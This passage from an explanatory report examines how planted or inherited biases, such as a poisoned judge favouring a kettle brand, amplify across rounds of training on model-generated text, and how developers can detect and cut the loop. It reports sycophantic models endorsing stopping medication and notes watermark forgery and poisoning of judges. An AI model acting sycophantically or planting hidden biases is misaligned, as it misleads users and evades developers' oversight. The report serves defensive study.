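Traits grew mainly when the datasets were tiny, and small changes could reverse the growth. The lucky trait grew when the seed model learned from 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

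The researchers then reran cases that had amplified, with new random numbers for sampling and training. Starting from the same seed model, none of ten reruns reproduced one lucky case, and five of ten reproduced one sycophancy case. They also tried retraining the seed model itself. Across all the reruns, the results were:

| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, retrained seed model |
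|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The right-hand column may make amplification look more fragile than it is. Planting hopelessness required a very exact number of seed examples. Going from 14 to 16 took the seed model from the 5% mark to the 40% mark, and two more took it past 80%. A retrained seed model therefore often lacked the trait, which left nothing to amplify. Because an attacker could check that a trait had taken hold before releasing anything, the left-hand column is the fairer test of growth. In that column, hopelessness grew again more often than not.

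To imitate the web route, the researchers had models continue neutral openings, such as "Teenager wins national science competition", into free-form documents. They tested three traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait amplified in 12 of 270 chains: five with bliss, five with Nvidia pessimism and two with misalignment. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. These cases were somewhat more robust than the chat ones, since the trait also amplified in several reruns of one of them with different training settings.

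Nobody measured how long a bias like the preference for Brenmoor lasts in these chains. Pessimism about Nvidia sounds like the closest match, but the test asked about things like changing careers and forgetting to water a houseplant, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for general caution, not opinions about Nvidia. The researchers considered a view about one company too narrow to survive many rounds, which is a reasonable guess because such a view would rarely come up in answers about everyday dilemmas.

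### Preferences that push the same way every round

The exception was DPO. The researchers first trained an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model on 100 pairs of answers in which the winner showed the trait and the loser came from the ordinary model. In each later round, they continued training from the latest weights on 40 to 160 new pairs. The latest model always wrote the winners and the ordinary model the losers, so no judge compared the answers. This setup represents a company that keeps updating one model while its users always prefer the newest version.

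Lucky and bliss grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme level. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each round restarted from the ordinary model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second round.

Keeping the weights was not enough to amplify the trait. The researchers found no amplification when they trained one model continuously on its own documents, without winners and losers. With winners and losers, amplification persisted when the losers came from the model two generations back instead of the ordinary model. Amplification requires training that consistently pushes the trait in one direction, as well as weights that retain the result.

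The mathematics of DPO shows where the push comes from. An answer $y$ turns up more often as a winner than as a loser in proportion to $\pi_{j-1}(y)/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_{j-1}$ is the latest model and $\pi_0$ the ordinary one. DPO therefore learns the logarithm of this ratio as its reward, and the formula for ideal preference training gives

$$\pi_j(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

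Let $L_j$ be the increase in the trait's log-odds over the ordinary model after round $j$, and treat all answers with the trait alike. If each round continues from the latest weights, $L_j = (1 + 1/\beta)\,L_{j-1}$. If each round restarts from the ordinary model, $L_j = L_{j-1}/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values tested, the shift would grow elevenfold per round if training continues and tenfold if it restarts, so in theory restarting should hardly slow the growth.

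Keeping the weights between rounds probably helped in practice because training on so few pairs moves a model only a short way towards the ideal result. Suppose one round can multiply the odds of praise for Brenmoor by at most 2.7. A model that restarts from 2% each round never gets past about 5%, while one that keeps its weights goes from 2% to 5%, 13%, 29% and 52% over four rounds.

On this reading, restarting might protect less when each round includes much more preference training. The large-dataset exception is consistent with this, but when the researchers raised the learning rate up to thirtyfold in restarted runs, the trait grew very little and the models mostly became incoherent. Companies use far larger preference datasets than 160 pairs, and the experiments don't show whether restarting would still work with datasets that large.

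### Does incoherence stop a growing bias?

When a trait grew in the chains that copied text, it usually ruined the writing. By the last rounds, one model scored close to the maximum for luckiness, but its answers were mostly rows of emojis. A hopeless model repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. Few people would publish such text, quality filters would remove much of it, and a developer would notice the problem before release.

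Roe and colleagues call this a natural shield, but their results include exceptions. Models with amplified sycophancy stayed fluent on the surface while praising people for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery. In the DPO chains, coherence ratings usually stayed high, although average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth round in the example they examined.

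They also estimated how many plausible next words a model had at each point. In the lucky DPO runs, this number at first rose along with the trait, so the models weren't just repeating a few stock phrases. It fell sharply in three runs, all with weak penalties and relatively large datasets, and the outputs of those runs also became incoherent.

A brand preference is even less likely to damage the writing than bliss or luckiness, which are matters of tone and affect every sentence as they grow stronger. A model could recommend Brenmoor in every kettle answer and still write well. The protection therefore works best against biases that users would notice anyway.

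### Political news and longer answers

Results from older and smaller models are less reassuring. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on US political news and then repeatedly on articles it had generated. The starting set had 1,518 articles, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, according to HackerNoon's *Measuring Political Bias in GPT-2*, a repost of an early version of the study. GPT-2's output still leaned further to the right from one generation to the next.

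GPT-2 already leaned right before any fine-tuning. In early results reposted as *How GPT-2 Gets More Politically Biased Over Time*, 47.9% of the articles it wrote at that stage were centrist and 46.8% were right-leaning, which leaves about 5% for the left. One of the three methods used to generate text was also deterministic, with no random sampling. Always choosing likely outputs can exaggerate a majority pattern even when no judge is involved, as in the nurse example from Taori and Hashimoto.

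Wang and colleagues changed their conclusions about remedies between versions of their paper. In October 2024, they reported that keeping some original articles in each round, or keeping all earlier data, effectively reduced both model collapse and the growth of bias. In May 2025, they reported that bias could keep growing even when collapse was under control. They also found that largely different sets of neurons drive the two effects, so a remedy for collapse won't necessarily stop bias from growing.

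*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied answer length in Llama-2-7B. In each round, the model wrote several answers to prompts from a public dialogue dataset, and another language model ranked them for helpfulness. The model was then trained with DPO on the best and worst answers, continuing from its current weights. Its answers grew longer each round, becoming much longer than those of the same model before preference training and longer than those of a version trained with ordinary RLHF.

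The researchers then added a sentence telling the judge to be "a laconic agent and prefer concise answers". Answers lengthened more slowly and remained about as helpful. When the instruction demanded extreme brevity, helpfulness fell sharply. The inserted preference changed how a trait developed over many rounds, which is closer to a planted bias than anything in the other chains. But the same judge stayed in place throughout, so the experiment can't show what would happen after it was replaced.

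Another test by Ren and colleagues involved no training. Chatbots inferred from examples which objects could switch on a light and then wrote examples for the next round. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the belief that the screen was off approached certainty at five of the six bias strengths tested. However, the misleading prompt was present in every round, so the test didn't show whether the bias would persist through the returned examples alone.

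### Gender gaps in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, followed a bias that comes from human writing. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training data for the next round. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so roughly half of each text was human-written. In the other, it was shown three real biographies and wrote a whole new one.

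To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each of 28 professions and combined the differences into one gap, in percentage points. The calculation squares the differences before averaging, so large differences count heavily.

| Rounds after the first training | Human text only | Real openings, weights kept | Real openings, restarted | Whole texts, weights kept | Whole texts, restarted |
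|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

In the human-only column, repeated training on real biographies didn't widen the gap, so machine-written text seems to be responsible for the increase. But much of the increase came in the first round, and the later rounds were uneven. Keeping the weights led to a larger final gap than restarting did with real openings, but a smaller one with whole texts, so it's unclear from this study whether restarting helps.

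The averages also depend on a few professions. In the chain with real openings and retained weights, the accuracy gap favouring women among nurses grew from about 9 points to 43, and the gap favouring men among attorneys grew from 21 to 49. These two professions account for about two thirds of the increase in the average squared gap. The gap for physicians jumped from 5 to 44 points in one round and fell to 12 in the next. The tables give a single value per round without a margin of error, so a change of two or three points in the overall gap may mean little.

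Proskurina and colleagues argue that unfairness grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely moved. Their other indicator, how predictable each round's own training text was, is weaker evidence because text can become easier to predict by losing variety.

In the chain with whole texts and retained weights, the gap shrank again after the second round. By the end, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would score on a four-option test. The model may have become too damaged to express its bias consistently, much as incoherence limited some of the traits planted by Roe and colleagues.

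### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Models | Bias in the starting model | Weights kept | What selects the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, copying | 1–70 billion parameters | Little or none | Mostly no | Nothing | Mostly level or fading |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | 4 billion | Little or none | Yes | Latest model always wins | Growth, strong for two of four traits |
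| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | Yes | Apparently | Nothing | Growth |
| Ren and colleagues, answer length | 7 billion | Yes | Yes | Another language model | Growth |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Yes | Both tested | Nothing | Growth, uneven |

The origin of the bias probably explains much of the disagreement. When Roe and colleagues restarted from an ordinary model, it had almost none of the trait and had to learn it again from the text. GPT-2 already leaned right, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gender gap of 10.3 points before it saw the biographies, so in those chains the model could combine its own bias with the bias in the text. This matches the difference between a bias in the data and one in the prior, and it suggests that a new base model trained from random weights is more like the restarted chains.

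The subject matter helped too. Every biography describes a person with a gender and a profession, so the bias can affect all of the training text. Similarly, a political bias can appear throughout a collection of political news, and a length bias can affect every answer. A preference for Brenmoor, by contrast, can affect only text about kettles.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. Bias grew in the smallest models, but Roe and colleagues' document test included models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and only 12 of its 270 chains showed amplification. They also saw hopelessness grow repeatedly in a 70-billion-parameter model. Small models may be worse at reproducing the proportions in their data, but none of these studies isolates that effect.

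The experiments used from 30 documents to more than 27,000 biographies per round. Roe and colleagues found that larger samples made planted traits steadier. Guo and colleagues expect their limit of 50,000 passages per generation to slow the growth of a bias but not prevent it. More text seems to reduce random variation without removing a consistent bias.

That push is clearest when the answers are selected and each round of training starts from the previous round's weights, as in both DPO experiments. A company comes close to these conditions when it regularly updates one chatbot on user preferences, but not when it trains a new base model on a web crawl.

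### What the chains leave out

In all of these chains, text goes straight from one model to its successor. On the web, text from people and other chatbots would dilute it. If the biased model wrote 7.2% of the new kettle advice, as in the earlier web example, even a model that copied its training data perfectly would lose about 93% of the excess praise in each round in which new text replaced the old. A trait that lasts 20 rounds in a closed chain could therefore disappear from web data within two or three. The closed chains are better evidence about companies that reuse their own models' answers.

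None of the experiments mixes model outputs with human text at the scale of pretraining. Roe and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights on at most a few thousand texts per round. Even the 27,752 biographies come to only about 2 million tokens, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion. A small test might miss a bias that needs thousands of examples to have an effect, or show a strong effect from one that might be negligible in a web crawl.

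None of the chains includes a secretly poisoned judge, either. The concise judge in the answer-length experiment followed an open instruction and affected every comparison. A judge that favours the Brenmoor kettle would affect only the rare comparisons where an answer mentions it, so the bias would probably grow much more slowly than one for length or luckiness.

No one built a new judge in each generation from the latest model or its data. The DPO chains by Roe and colleagues come closest in effect. Because the latest model always won against the ordinary one, each round rewarded the whole difference between them. A judge that inherited the latest model's entire bias would reward the same things. Lucky and bliss grew strongly under this rule, with no outside text to dilute them. But a real judge might inherit only a small part of the bias, and these experiments don't measure how much.

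## Where the loop can be detected and cut

A developer who suspects a particular bias could use a few hundred test answers to measure how much of it a new judge has inherited. Cutting the loop is harder because each countermeasure acts on one link, and the bias can often return through another.

### A test for every new judge

To look for the Brenmoor bias, a developer takes ordinary answers to kettle questions and copies each one, changing only the recommended brand. Every new judge scores both versions. If the judge compares answers side by side, the developer presents each pair in both orders. The average score difference estimates the bonus $b$. The developer also asks each newly released model ordinary kettle questions and counts how often it praises Brenmoor.

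A clean judge may prefer one brand name for innocent reasons, so a judge from before the suspected poisoning should score the same pairs. If $d_t$ is the average difference for the judge of generation $t$, and $d_0$ is the average for the old judge, the quantity to follow is

$$D_t = d_t - d_0.$$

Judges use different scales, so the developer should first divide each difference by that judge's typical gap between a good and a bad answer. Pairs about other little-known brands serve as a control, because a new judge might favour unfamiliar names in general more than the old one did.

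When a judge gives only a verdict, about 35 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a 73% win rate for Brenmoor from an even split, but detecting a 55% win rate would take almost 800.

| Judge's preference for Brenmoor | Praise in the models' answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, because the old judge is still in use | Rises, then levels off | The planted bias is still acting directly |
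| None | Falls slowly | Old text keeps returning |
| Grows with each new judge | Rises | New judges are learning the bias |
| None | Rises | Praise tends to come with better answers, or the training text has changed |

The last row is easy to miss because matched pairs can't reveal a link between praise and quality like the one in Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment. The developer should therefore also count, in the real preference data, how often praise appears only in the winner and how often only in the loser.

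### What should the test look for?

A test about kettles cannot detect a preference for a bank. But testing 5,000 brands with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 50 by chance, so a broad search can only suggest candidates for a second test on new answers.

Developers can find candidate biases in user complaints, as happened with the goblins. They could also have an old and a new judge score the same large set of answers, then look for words that are unusually common in the answers the new judge scores higher. This works only if the old judge lacks the bias and the bias is tied to particular words. Developers may also find candidates by considering commercial motives, such as those of a company that sells kettles and supplied some of the annotators.

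A test can be very sensitive when the feature it looks for is known. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted harmless preferences in judges so that the judges' owners could later recognize models trained on the judges' scores. On a 100-point scale, the judge added 5 points when a good enough answer used a chosen convention or solution method, and subtracted 5 when it used the alternative. The trained models never saw text written by the judge.

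Planting one preference at a time raised the share of correct answers that followed it by 6 to 65 percentage points compared with the same training without the preference. In a separate detection test with four preferences at once, all eight marked models scored higher than all 100 comparable models trained without them. These results are cleaner evidence that a judge's bias can pass to a model than the earlier poisoning experiments, in which the models had also seen poisoned answers. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the features they chose could appear in a large share of code or math answers. They didn't test whether a later judge would inherit the preferences.

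### When one tool filters, trains and grades

A biased judge is hardest to notice if the developer also uses it to filter training data and grade the finished model. Suppose a new model is no better than its predecessor but praises Brenmoor in 13% of its kettle answers instead of 2%. A judge that adds 1 point for such praise would rate the new model's kettle answers 0.11 points higher on average. The developer would see an improvement, and removing the bias would look like a loss of quality.

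Perspective API, a free tool from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, is a documented parallel. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Some also trained toxicity classifiers on its scores and then graded those classifiers against the same tool.

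Perspective too often rated African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content as toxic. Using it to filter training data removed too much of this text. A model trained on little of this text could still get a good toxicity score, because the tool that graded the model made the same mistakes as the filter.

Nobody planted these errors, and Hartmann and colleagues didn't measure whether they grew from one model to the next. They argue for a self-reinforcing loop from qualitative evidence and a literature review. Their work shows how a shared tool can hide an error, but not that it amplifies one.

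Perspective also shows why a developer should keep the old judge itself. Jigsaw retrained the tool without clearly marking versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Jigsaw plans to close the service at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve a fixed baseline. A developer who relies on a judge hosted by another company could lose the baseline for $D_t$ in the same way.

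### Replacing the judge

Replacing a biased judge keeps more of its bias from entering the loop, provided the new judge doesn't share that bias. A replacement from another company or model family may be less independent than it seems.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared the mistakes of 18 models from six families. Two models may fail together because a question is hard, so the researchers estimated how often each would fail at a given difficulty and looked for more shared failures than those rates predicted. They found them both within and across families. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, formed a group with overlapping mistakes.

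A judge's approval of another model's answers tended to be less reliable the more mistakes the two models shared, with a correlation of about 0.5. Some of this may reflect the models' accuracy, because a judge's approvals will include more wrong answers when the model being judged makes more mistakes. The study also doesn't establish why models share mistakes, and models that share mistakes on exam questions don't necessarily share preferences about products such as kettles.

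Combining three judges helped mostly because the more accurate ones were given more weight, which raised joint accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%. Also reducing the weight of judges with overlapping mistakes raised it only to 88.2%.

Replacing a biased judge with a clean one doesn't remove the biased answers already in the data, and the bias fades slowly if most of the response pool comes from the previous model. This is a reason to clean both the data and the reward, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

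### Returning to older weights

A developer can also restart from weights saved before the contamination. This removes any preference stored in the current weights, and it stopped most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' preference-training chains. But if the developer then trains on the same contaminated answers, the model can learn the preference again.

Ordinary further training is a poor substitute for restarting. In the models that Li and colleagues marked, fine-tuning on general examples weakened preferences for surface conventions without erasing them, and preferences for solution methods had barely changed after 1,024 steps. Training on examples balanced between the two alternatives worked better, reducing a joint effect of about 15 points to 7.2, and rewarding the opposite preferences reduced it to 1.8. Both of these targeted methods require knowing which preferences to correct,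 whereas restarting requires knowing only roughly when the contamination began.

Restarting from an old base model means repeating all the later training, and the old model has no information about recent events or products. A developer could avoid going back further than necessary by building small reward models from several saved versions and giving each the paired test.

### Limiting one model's share of the answers

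The bias is unlikely to grow if the biased model writes only a small part of the response pool, so a developer could cap each model's share.

The cap should apply to groups of related models. Suppose a pool draws equally on 22 models, a biased judge with an odds factor of 5 stays in use, and 1% of neutral kettle advice praises Brenmoor. If one model in the pool carries the bias, praise settles at about 1.2% of the pool's kettle advice. If eight models have learned from the biased model and behave like it, praise settles at about 22%, even though no single model supplies more than 5% of the answers.

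Few developers would exclude all model-written answers from training to prevent a minor, hypothetical bias, because they would usually lose too much performance. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 to 2,400 worked solutions by a larger model, and its accuracy on a test of school math problems rose from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

A more realistic compromise is to keep model-written answers for math and code, where software can check the result, and to rely more on people for product advice. This isn't completely safe, because Li and colleagues transmitted their preferences through math and code, but it would remove the answers that most directly teach a model which brand to recommend.

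### Older text and AI-text filters

Developers can weaken the web route by keeping training text from before chatbots became common. The date of a crawl is more useful than the date on a page, since a page in a 2021 crawl must have existed by then. If this older text made up half of the kettle advice in each training set, it would halve the recirculated share.

Old text can't entirely replace new text, because it contains no advice about kettles released last year. If Brenmoor is a recent company, older text may not mention it at all.

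A developer might instead delete new pages that an AI-text detector flags. In the earlier example, the biased model wrote 10% of the kettle advice in a crawl. With Open Pangram's error rates for English, deleting every flagged page would reduce that share to about 4%. If the detector caught only half of the biased model's text, the share would be almost 7%.

The detector's errors also change which pages remain. AI text that looks most human is most likely to survive, so the next model may learn to write text that is harder to detect. Open Pangram also wrongly flags human pages that mix English with another language far more often than English-only ones, so deleting all flagged pages would cut the ratio of mixed-language to English-only human pages by about a quarter. Like Perspective, such a filter would reduce one group's writing in the training data.

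### Watermarks and the traces they leave

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text more reliably than style does. When several next words fit equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one the model uses. Someone with the key can check whether a text follows the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method. The EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026.

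A provider could use its own watermark key to remove its model's text from its next crawl, which would cut the most direct web route. But a watermark is hard to detect in short or factual passages, such as a two-sentence kettle recommendation, and a complete rewrite removes it. One company's key also can't identify another company's text. For now, Anthropic offers detection only to eligible organizations, such as regulators and news media.

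Watermarked text can also leave a trace in models trained on it, which researchers call radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers by another model, some of them watermarked. The watermark favoured a changing quarter of the vocabulary, so a model not trained on watermarked text should predict favoured tokens about 25% of the time. Across the 225,000 predictions the researchers scored, a rate of 25.4% or more would have about a 1 in 100,000 probability of occurring by chance.

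With access to the model's weights, the researchers reached that level of confidence when just 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, even without knowing which texts the developer had used. With access only to the model's answers, they needed at least 10%. A second round of fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. The test must also exclude repeated word sequences. When the researchers left them in, it gave overwhelming but false evidence of a watermark in models that had not been trained on watermarked text.

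In the 2026 study of worked solutions, Sander and colleagues found that three watermarks, including SynthID, passed into the smaller model. All the solutions in those runs were watermarked, and the researchers had copies of them. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from pretraining. The training corpus had two billion tokens and contained each watermarked benchmark question four times, but the radioactivity test found no significant trace, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13.

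A positive result would show that a model had learned from another model's watermarked text, but not that it had picked up a particular bias from that text. The new model could have learned the watermark from math solutions and the bias toward Brenmoor from its judge. Someone could also forge the evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) warns that an attacker can train a model to imitate another model's watermark and then publish damaging text that appears to come from the other model.

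### Records of writers and judges

A developer who records the origin of each training example doesn't have to infer it from such traces. The record for each answer would include the model that wrote it, the judge that scored it, the exact version of each, and the date. Hartmann and colleagues recommend similar records for evaluations, and EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used open testing tool, already gives each task a version number that changes when the task does.

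With these records, a developer could compare how often each model's answers praise Brenmoor and calculate the recirculated share instead of guessing it. If a judge turned out to be biased, the developer could find every example it had scored and have a clean judge rescore them. Rescoring requires the losing answers, so developers should keep them even when they train only on the winners.

Records of which model wrote a text work best for datasets whose answers developers generate themselves or get from a known source. Most chatbot text on the web has no label, and merging datasets can lose the labels that do exist. A record of the model that wrote a text may also miss an older influence. For example, a small model may have learned its kettle advice from the biased one without any record of the link.
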